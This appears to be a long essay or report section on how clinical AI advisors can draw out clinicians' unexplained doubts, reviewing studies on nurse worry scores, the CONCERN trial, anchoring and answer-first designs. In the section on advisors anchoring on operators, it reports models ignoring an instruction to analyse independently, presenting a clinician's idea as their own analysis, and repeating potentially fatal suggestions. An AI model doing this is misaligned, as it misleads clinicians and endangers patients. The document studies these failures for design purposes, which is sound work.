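The nurse can use the last indicator to record a worry that fits none of the others. The second-to-last is for the patient's own doubt, which sensors cannot measure. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, when nurses worried about patients who later had complications, the reason they gave was often that the patients themselves reported getting worse.

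*Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) followed 3,522 patients on three surgical wards of a Dutch hospital. Nurses filled in the score every shift and whenever they felt worried. Of these patients, 97 went unexpectedly to an intensive care or high-dependency unit and 5 others died unexpectedly. Before these events, nurses had recorded worry and the indicators more often for these 102 patients than for the rest, even when vital signs had barely changed and were still below the threshold for calling a rapid response team. The more indicators a nurse had ticked, the more likely the patient was to have such an event.

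The area under the curve, a standard measure of prediction, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had one of these events scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Here it was 0.81 for worry alone, 0.85 for the nine indicators, 0.86 for an early warning score based on vital signs, and 0.91 for the indicators and the early warning score together. The gain from combining them suggests that nurses had noticed things that the vital signs did not show. The Mayo study did not make this comparison on the same patients. But some of the gain may be circular, because 97 of the 102 events were admissions that a worried nurse could have helped bring about.

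Nurses' worry is most useful to an advisor when the patient's vital signs are normal. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) covers a year on three surgical wards, where nurses took 46,571 sets of measurements. Vital signs were normal in 18,727 sets, and nurses recorded worry in 605 of those (3%). In these 605 cases, they called the attending physician 62 times, and more than half of the calls (at least 32) led to necessary interventions.

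The other 543 worries did not lead to a call. The nurse may have dealt with the problem, decided it was nothing, or been reluctant to disturb a doctor, and we cannot tell which from these figures. The workload was small, however. Across three wards, nurses had fewer than two worries a day about patients with normal vital signs and made about one call every six days.

Nurses mostly approve of the list. In *The content validity of the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS)*, a student thesis, nurses at two hospitals rated how relevant each indicator was. Every indicator reached at least 0.79 on an index from 0 to 1 except agitation, which fell just short at 0.77.

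Compared with a bare rating, a list gives the doctor a place to start and reminds the nurse of signs that are easy to forget. It also lets a designer see which ticks repeat information the advisor already has, as most of the correct gut feelings in Riga would have. But a list can only include cues that somebody thought of in advance. The broken leg in Meehl's example would have no box, so a list needs an "other" option that does not require an explanation.

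### The cost of demanding reasons

Requiring a reason for every doubt would let colleagues check the reasons and would discourage frivolous objections. But it would also exclude the neonatal nurses who recognised infections without knowing how, and in some experiments people made worse judgments after explaining themselves.

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters for Consumer Reports had ranked them 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others just rated them. The average correlation with the trained tasters' ranking was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. Wilson and Schooler think that people come up with plausible reasons that are easy to put into words, then change their opinion to fit. Their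 second experiment, on students choosing college courses, had a similar result.

A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient could make the same mistake. If asked for a reason, the nurse might write "temperature slightly up", see that this is a weak reason, and withdraw a doubt that had come from something else. But the students were judging how much they liked jams, which is different from predicting an outcome, and they were not experts. In a 1989 experiment by Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn, giving reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject but not of those who knew a lot. Experienced operators may therefore be fairly safe from this mistake.

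Putting a memory into words can also interfere with it, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, and everyone tried to pick him out of a set of photographs. In the first experiment, 38% of those who had described the face succeeded, compared with 64% of the others.

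More than twenty laboratories repeated the procedure for a joint report in 2014 and found that the effect was real but depended on timing. When people described the robber straight after the video and saw the photographs 20 minutes later, the description lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes and wrote the description just before seeing the photographs, the description lowered correct identifications by 16 points. The robber was always among the photographs, so these results can't fully separate worse recognition from greater reluctance to choose anyone.

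Recognising a face is very different from sensing that a dose is wrong, but the timing result suggests a simple precaution. The advisor can record the operator's rating before inviting the operator to explain it. The operator can add to the record but not overwrite the first rating, which still counts if the explanation is weak or missing. The designer can then test whether the first or the revised rating predicts outcomes better.

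The launch of the space shuttle Challenger shows the risk of insisting on numbers. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the freezing weather forecast for the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the rockets' joints. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and NASA officials challenged the link with temperature.

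One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission that he could not quantify his concern. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

The engineers presented their reasons in charts, but they had no estimate of the risk, even though the data to produce one existed. When they discussed temperature, they concentrated on the flights with damaged seals, which seemed to show no clear pattern. The pattern became clear when the commission added the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, using only data from before the accident,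 estimated that the risk of a catastrophic seal failure was 13% or more at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

This case suggests that the person who raises a doubt should not have to do the arithmetic, although, like Petrov's, it is no evidence that such doubts are usually right. NASA treated the missing number as a weakness in the objection, but the worry could have prompted someone to go through the full flight history. An AI advisor is well suited to that work. If a nurse reports unease about a drug in patients who have just had surgery, the advisor can look up how similar patients fared, and the nurse does not have to come up with a probability. Whether operators should ever state their doubt as a numerical adjustment is a separate question about how to weigh doubts.

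### Interviews by a language model

A good interviewer can draw out words that an operator would not find alone, as Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did with neonatal nurses, but such interviews need trained people and a lot of time. A language model could ask similar questions on any ward, at any hour and on a large scale. Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* describes a project in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an AI interviewer to collect responses from nearly 81,000 people in 70 languages.

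Letting an ordinary chatbot choose its own questions is probably not enough. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) studies interviews about what people need from new software, where much of the important knowledge is also unspoken. Free-form chat with a language model often failed to uncover implicit requirements systematically, and the model's early questions were generic, like asking a nurse "Can you tell me more about your concern?" Asking "What would you have expected this patient to look like by now?" at least gives the nurse something to compare the patient with.

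Developers have tried to make the questions fit the person better. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM interviewer with 246 participants. The interviewer uses people's answers to estimate how much they know and adjusts its next questions, so a senior nurse would not have to answer questions written for a student. The model runs on local hardware, which matters for privacy if the conversation is about patients.

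*Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) is closer to the problem of unexplained doubts. Its AI interviewer imitates Descriptive Experience Sampling, a method for getting people to describe what was in their mind at a particular moment without adding theories about it. The developers fed the AI the participants' side of existing interviews and compared its choices with the human expert's at the same points. They also tried it on simulated participants and on researchers. The evaluation so far is qualitative and measures how closely the AI follows expert practice, which doesn't establish that doubts collected this way would predict anything.

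*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini et al., 2025) tests an agent on simulated company employees, which are also language models. The agent asks them what the columns in a data table mean, and follows up when one employee mentions another who may know more. It recovered everything in 94.9% of 864 runs, the most impressive figure in this area, often without speaking to the one specialist who knew it all. Each simulated employee either knew a fact and could state it when asked, or did not know it. The agent's problem was finding the right employee to ask. That is a real difficulty in large companies, but a nurse who knows something and can't say it faces a different one.

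A conversation also takes longer than a tick-box, and its questions can suggest answers. If the model asks "Is it the breathing?", an operator looking for a reason may settle on the breathing, much as Wilson and Schooler think their students settled on whatever reason came to mind. So an interview is best offered as an option after the rating, for doubts serious enough to be worth a few minutes. Its questions should be about this patient and give few hints about the answer.

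### Supposing that it went wrong

In a premortem, a method Gary Klein popularised in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, the leader tells the team before a project starts that the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then members take turns reading one out until the leader has them all. An advisor might say to Dr. Parker, "It is tomorrow, and this patient has had a serious bleed. What happened?" That could remind Dr. Parker of the patient's remark about an earlier bad experience with blood thinners, which a plain "Do you have any concerns?" might not.

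Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, their term for looking back on a future event as if it had already happened. People in the study gave more reasons for an event when told that it had definitely happened, and this certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or the future. The study counted the reasons but did not check whether they were correct, although Klein wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%.

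A later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. That helps if the plan is bad, but an advisor also gives good recommendations, and a premortem could lower operators' confidence in those too.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) has a similar limitation, because the researchers counted risks without testing whether they were real. Teams listed the risks of an AI system with or without help from a network of AI agents. Those with help listed 21.1 risks on average, and those without listed 15.6. Both groups named 5.2 immediate risks, and the extra ones were all indirect consequences. An operator deciding about a drug tonight mainly needs the immediate risks.

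Almost anyone can explain an imagined failure, so getting an explanation from an operator provides hardly any information. If nurses can think of a reason for 95% of bad recommendations and 90% of good ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Only the explanation's content is useful, and somebody has to check it. Asking operators to explain an imagined failure therefore suits slow, high-stakes decisions such as a major operation, or the planning stage of the advisor itself, when developers have time to respond to the failures clinicians imagine, but not a ward where the advisor makes hundreds of recommendations a day.

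### Reading worry from behaviour

If experts find it hard to describe what they know, it may be better to watch what they do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and condensed the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations, with replies by both novices and experts, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to work out the experts' thinking. Novice tutors then wrote replies using either the three-step guide or GPT-4o's. On a 10-point scale, the replies written with GPT-4o's guide were about half a point closer to the experts' own.

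The replies improved mostly in how caring they sounded, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. GPT-4o also did the scoring. When it had to condense its guide into three steps, the guide lost its advantage over the tutors' own account, which is a reason to be wary of forcing tacit knowledge into a tidy form. The guide also covers good practice in general rather than doubts about particular cases.

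The CONCERN system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) gets closer to that. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, observe that a worried nurse does more than the rules require, by checking the patient more often and at unusual times and by adding comments to the chart. Their model counts these entries and gives little weight to the values in them. For example, it uses the fact that a nurse took a temperature at 3 a.m. more than the reading itself. The 2021 version used 15 kinds of entry, each split into common and uncommon times, along with 21 topics from nursing notes and four measures of time.

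The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples. In one, a nurse takes vital signs every two hours although ward policy requires them every six. In the other, a nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 when it is usually around 90. Every hour, the system processes the last 24 hours of records and marks each patient green for low risk, yellow for increased risk or red for high risk. The colour appears on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can click on it to see which factors produced it and how it has changed over up to three days.

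Rossetti and colleagues found that an event was about as likely 48 hours after a red CONCERN score as it was 6 hours after a high score on two common early warning scores. The often repeated claim that CONCERN gives 42 hours' more warning comes from this comparison of how strongly the scores predict events over different lengths of time. It does not mean that each patient turned red 42 hours before the other scores rose. In a model with all three scores, a red CONCERN score multiplied the risk of an event by 6.7, and high values on the other two multiplied it by 1.7 and 1.6, so nurses' behaviour added a good deal to what those two scores predicted. But the events included rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, which worried nurses help to bring about.

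The main advantage is that nurses have nothing to fill in. Rossetti and colleagues point out that both the Worry Factor and the Dutch score add to nurses' paperwork.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the system in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. They randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals, half to display the colours and half to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 of them in the CONCERN group. The adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, and the adjusted risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher.

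| First event during the stay | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |

NEJM Journal Watch calculates an absolute reduction of one death per 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues see the extra transfers as part of the benefit, because patients who reach intensive care early are more likely to survive. That is plausible, though each transfer also takes up a scarce bed.

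The table counts only the first event in each stay, and these counts plus the patients who went home without an event add up exactly to the size of each group. A patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there therefore counts as a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN units transferred more patients, some of the deaths they seem to have avoided may have happened later. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because even if all the additional transferred patients had died, they would make up less than half of the difference in deaths. But the table also leaves out deaths after sepsis and cardiac arrest, so it does not give total hospital mortality.

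Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page lists a follow-up analysis of 1,013 hospital stays with an unplanned transfer, in which fewer of the patients from CONCERN units died. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because CONCERN may lead doctors to transfer patients who are less ill, which would lower the death rate among transferred patients even if nobody benefited.

The reported 11.2% reduction in length of stay with CONCERN is probably wrong. Rossetti and colleagues give that figure, Columbia University repeats it, and later work cites the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 for it. But the trial's adjusted ratio of 0.914 and its average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both correspond to an 8.6% reduction. The benefit is real either way, but a hospital planning its beds should use the smaller number.

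The groups also differed somewhat at the start. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had 9, and the usual-care patients had slightly more chronic illness. The researchers adjusted for both.

The main limitation for someone designing an advisor that asks for doubts is that nobody asked the nurses anything. Outcomes improved when a hospital made nurses' existing behaviour visible to the whole team, but the trial didn't test whether nurses would report the same worries if asked, or whether asking would save lives. The CONCERN units also received training, posters and a new display, and no group had the same display with a score based on vital signs. So we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the nurses' knowledge and how much from a prominent coloured icon.

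### Combining behaviour with vital signs

In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the value of the nurses' signals separately. They used records from 208 American hospitals covering 63,285 intensive care patients, 5.4% of whom died or had a cardiac arrest. The patients who died or had an arrest averaged 37.5 heart-rate entries in the day under study, compared with 24.7 for the others.

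They measured success by the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes that trigger an alarm):

F = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The F-measure was 0.16 for a standard score based on vital signs, 0.19 for counts of nurses' entries and 0.25 for both together. One passage in the paper gives slightly different figures for the first two, but the combination scores clearly higher in both versions. Precision rose from 12% with vital signs alone to 26% with both, so there were about three false alarms for every correct one instead of seven. A more elaborate method that looked for patterns in the timing of entries did much worse than simple counts, scoring 0.06.

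The jump from 0.16 to 0.25 probably overstates what nurses contribute. The vital-sign score used a fixed cut-off, while the researchers fitted the combined model to the data, which gave it an advantage. They also fitted the model with only nurses' entries, so comparing its 0.19 with 0.25 is fairer, but the difference shows what vital signs add to nurses' behaviour. To measure what nurses add, Wan and colleagues would have needed to fit a model to the vital signs alone. The patients were also all in intensive care, where nurses take measurements frequently whether or not they are worried.

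Other traces may also be useful. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* uses the messages clinicians send to each other's pagers. These messages and early warning scores reflected different aspects of deterioration, and combining the two predicted it better than either alone.

Traces of behaviour mostly reveal worry about a patient rather than doubt about a recommendation. The withheld dose of metoprolol is an exception, because the nurse declined to carry out a specific instruction. An advisor can look for similar signs, such as an order that a doctor opens three times without signing, or a recommended drug that stays in the cabinet. These signs are ambiguous, since the doctor may have been interrupted, but the advisor could use them to decide when to ask a short question.

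The traces may also change once people know that a system reads them. The CONCERN researchers planned to update their model every three months in case nurses began to chart differently, but an interim check found no need to. Staffing is a harder problem, because a nurse with too many patients takes fewer extra measurements, however worried, and a model that counts entries could then rate the patient as low risk.

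## Asking before, with or after the recommendation

An advisor can ask Dr. Parker about doubts at three points. It can ask before it shows a recommendation, when Parker knows the patient but not the suggested dose. It can ask while it shows the recommendation, with the question beside "full dose". Or it can ask whether anything seems wrong after Parker accepts the dose but before the order goes to the pharmacy.

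The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency for a judgment to stay close to whatever answer came first. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people an unrelated question: what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations? The median guess was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

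Operators who see the recommendation first may anchor on it, while those who answer first may anchor on their own answer and dismiss good advice. If the advisor is a language model and receives the operator's answer before analysing the case, its recommendation may also drift towards that answer.

The timing also limits what an operator can report. Before seeing the recommendation, Parker can express unease about the patient or name a preferred dose, but can't yet doubt the recommendation itself. An advisor that asks only beforehand has to infer that doubt from the difference between Parker's answer and its own. It will miss any objection that occurs to Parker only after seeing the suggested dose.

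### Making people answer first

Requiring a first answer is a kind of cognitive forcing, a feature of a procedure or interface that makes people think before they can accept an easy answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions on lay people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

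Professionals react similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output with the X-ray. Others recorded provisional findings first and could revise them after seeing the output. The radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers when the AI's output differed. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful. For life-threatening findings, the order made very little difference.

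Radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They had already committed to an answer and seem to have treated the disagreement as the AI's mistake rather than a reason to check. This is a problem for anyone who wants to collect doubts. Asking for a rating of unease instead of a diagnosis might avoid it, though nobody in these studies tried that.

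Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a larger randomised experiment in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. In half the design, people answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the other half, they answered with the suggestion visible, then could revise after it was hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But among physicians who read explanations written by a language model, the share that Xu and colleagues class as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. Among lay people, the average rise was 8.4 points and not statistically significant.

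The measure of deference is crude because it counts anyone who got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such cases. Without help, the physicians' leading diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. If those cases were as hard as the rest, about three-quarters of the physicians would have missed all of them with no AI involved. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), Xu describes experienced physicians as much more resilient than lay people to the AI's mistakes, but the physicians' accuracy was already so low that those mistakes could not have reduced it much.

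Asking operators to answer before they see the recommendation may reduce deference with little effect on accuracy, because they then reject both good and bad advice more often. Suppose an operator and an advisor disagree in 100 cases, with the advisor right in 60, the operator in 30 and neither in 10. If answering first makes the operator 10 percentage points less likely to switch, whoever is right, the operator misses 6 corrections and avoids 3 errors, so correct decisions fall by 3. If the operator is right in 60 and the advisor in 30, correct decisions rise by 3. A design that only makes operators less likely to switch therefore does harm unless they are right at least as often as the advisor when the two disagree, and it helps only if they are right more often.

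Operators are not equally stubborn in every case. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model. Physicians adopted the correct answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right, but they also gave up a correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. So they could partly tell good advice from bad.

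People tend to hold on to their first answer more firmly when they are more confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, so holding on to a confident first answer is not much of a safeguard against error.

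### An answer on the screen

The simplest design puts the question next to the recommendation, as in "Full dose. Any concerns?" An experiment on film trivia suggests that this design will draw out very few doubts.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They picked questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so people had little to gain by following it. In the version closest to asking "Any concerns?", the AI's answer appeared automatically beside the question. People responded "I don't know" 35% of the time without the AI's answer and 1% of the time with it. When they earned money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones, the figures were 39% and 7%.

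Across all five experiments, with 3,132 participants, access to the AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to admit ignorance. In the experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

These were lay people answering trivia, and a physician who knows the patient has more knowledge to draw on. Saying "I don't know" is also different from saying "this is wrong". But an unexplained doubt begins as a feeling of uncertainty, and here a fluent answer eliminated nearly all "I don't know" responses even though the option stayed on the screen. People may not notice the effect either. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 278 online shoppers and found that AI summaries swayed them more when shown before customers' reviews, and that the shoppers often underestimated this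 influence. So asking "Did the recommendation affect your view?" probably won't reveal much.

### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to work through in an hour. The advisor was GPT-4 with a long set of custom instructions. For 27 physicians, the advisor gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary references such as PubMed, pasted them into the advisor with the case, read its response, and then kept or revised their answers.

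In both groups the advisor could also produce a table of the candidate diagnoses, showing whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed each one, and the evidence for and against it. The advisor left the table out in 10% of the clinician-first cases. An advisor that asks for doubts would need something similar, so that a disagreement is visible before anyone acts.

Physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician went first. The baseline was 75%, the clinician-first group's score on its initial answers. Everett and colleagues report a score for the AI alone of 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract, so neither group did better than the AI.

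The three-point gap between the orders was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which account for 4 of the 19 points and are the parts of the answer a physician would act on. Reading the AI's response still helped the clinician-first group with these parts, where their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

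Cases in which the clinician answered first lasted 57 seconds longer on average, out of about ten minutes, but this difference was not significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

The trial gives some support to showing the recommendation first, but its conditions favored the AI. The physician and the advisor read the same written case, so the physician had no patient to observe and had heard no remark that the advisor missed. If the advisor is more accurate and has all the facts, scores rise when physicians defer to it. A nurse at a bedside may know things the advisor doesn't, and the trial could not measure what happens to that information.

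### When the advisor anchors on the operator

Everett and colleagues had instructed the advisor to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. To check, they compared 29 clinician-first cases with 29 AI-first cases from the same two vignettes. In 48% of the clinician-first cases, the advisor's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. In the AI-first cases, where the advisor had not seen any physician's answers, its lists included all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

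The percentages are rough because they represent 14 cases against 1, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. But the gap is too large to dismiss as chance, and it complicates the comparison between the two orders. An advisor that repeats the physician's diagnoses has fewer new ones to offer, so the clinician-first group may have scored lower on final decisions partly because it received worse advice.

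A system that asks for doubts first risks false confirmation. Suppose Parker types "worried about a bleed" and the advisor then recommends a smaller dose because of the bleeding risk. Parker will take this for a second opinion, but the advisor may only be repeating Parker's own. A table of disagreements would show that the two agreed, and a mistaken worry would look better supported than before. This resembles sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, but it is harder to spot because the model presents the user's idea as its own analysis.

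A follow-up with newer models, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's reasoning added. Expert reasoning, which always included the correct diagnosis, made the models list that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of the gain came from copying. Misleading reasoning made them list it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely. GPT-4o listed it 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro on its higher reasoning setting showed no drop.

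The misleading reasoning also included bad suggestions for next steps, some of which expert raters judged potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions, while Gemini 3 Pro on the same setting repeated 11%. A designer should therefore run this test on the model the advisor uses, and again whenever that model changes.

The most direct remedy is to withhold the doubt from the model until it has made a recommendation. The software can run the model on the patient's record alone, save the result, then run it again with the doubt added. Parker would see both results and how much the doubt changed the advice. Telling the model to ignore the doubt is not a substitute, because that failed in Everett's trial.

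Designers can choose whether the operator answers before seeing the recommendation and whether the model makes its recommendation before receiving the operator's answer. These two choices are easy to confuse. A hospital can do both, and then any agreement between the operator and the model is informative because neither answer influenced the other.

How the software words a doubt for the model also matters. Lopez and colleagues found that explicitly telling the model the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning in the three models they tested. For a doubt, "the nurse feels uneasy and is not sure why" is usually more accurate than "the nurse thinks this is sepsis", and should also be safer.

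### What operators know and still give up

A first answer gives the operator something to compare with the recommendation, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator will use what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 online participants played hiring managers. After studying ten past decisions, they predicted whether a company would hire each candidate. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit and were told that the AI lacked it.

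The formula that generated the correct answers gave personality fit a weight of 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. The researchers set these weights so that people would be less accurate than the AI if they didn't have the personality fit rating, and more accurate than the AI if they did.

Participants always made an initial decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision. The researchers varied how much of the AI's reasoning they showed leading up to the recommendation.

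| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI when participants had the extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Participants gained from their private information in every group, but reading the AI's extensive reasoning reduced that gain by about a sixth. Shorter reasoning did little to help. Both versions raised agreement by about four percentage points, even though participants knew the reasoning left out the most important fact.

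Part of this loss may come from how the researchers measured the gain, which was accuracy on the second 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20. They report that showing the AI's reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same facts, so the groups that saw reasoning may have started higher and had less room to improve. The rise in agreement is harder to dismiss, because the AI was no better informed in those groups.

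Real private information is also harder to use. The participants had a number from 1 to 5, knew that it mattered and had practised using it. A nurse with a vague sense that a baby looks wrong has none of these advantages, and might drop the doubt more readily when a well-written argument contradicts it. But expertise could make nurses harder to persuade, and Chen and colleagues did not test experts. Until someone does, it seems sensible to show only the recommendation at first, ask for doubts, and then let the operator open the reasoning.

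### A plain recommendation against a list of options

If a firm recommendation crowds out the operator's judgment, a vaguer one might leave more room for it, and designers have had some reason to hope so. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while using interfaces that showed various information about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers argued that AI can support reasoning in many ways besides giving physicians a plan to accept or reject.

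Several of the same researchers then tested less directive advice in a randomised experiment and found the opposite of what they expected. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, recruited 228 American critical care physicians. Each chose treatments for four to six difficult cases from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each also decided one case with no advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

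The advice was often poor because the researchers deliberately chose complicated cases. The system did well on average across 6,928 past patients but worse on cases like these.

| Advice | Physicians' decisions that were optimal | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
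| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a plain recommendation made significantly better decisions than those given options to avoid, and their decisions were also far better than the recommendations themselves. They tended to follow good recommendations, but when a recommendation was poor, many seem to have chosen a neighbouring plan, for example by keeping the suggested fluids and changing the drug. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

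The less directive formats did not protect judgment in this way. When the system listed options to consider, physicians chose those treatments more often, whether the list was good or bad. When it listed options to avoid, they followed its warnings even against good treatments. Conflicting options frustrated some physicians, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do.

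In this experiment, a firm recommendation apparently gave physicians something definite to test, whereas the case for less directive advice assumes that it invites people to stop thinking. A physician can compare one plan with the patient and notice what doesn't fit, but a list takes up attention that could go to the patient. One physician wrote of spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". If this explanation is right, doubts need a clear target, so an advisor that hedges may collect fewer or vaguer ones.

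But no kind of advice was significantly better than no advice. The plain recommendation came closest, with a nine-point advantage that could still be chance (p = 0.077). The experiment also varied the form of the advice but not its timing, and nobody asked the physicians for doubts. It therefore supports making a recommendation clear when one is shown, but it didn't test whether physicians should answer first.

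### Choosing when to ask

Time pressure makes people stick more closely to whichever came first, the recommendation or their own answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier experiments with non-experts. People who saw a wrong prediction first moved away from it more when they had longer to think. People who answered first were more willing to accept advice when they had longer to think. When time was short, people who saw the recommendation first decided faster and about as accurately.

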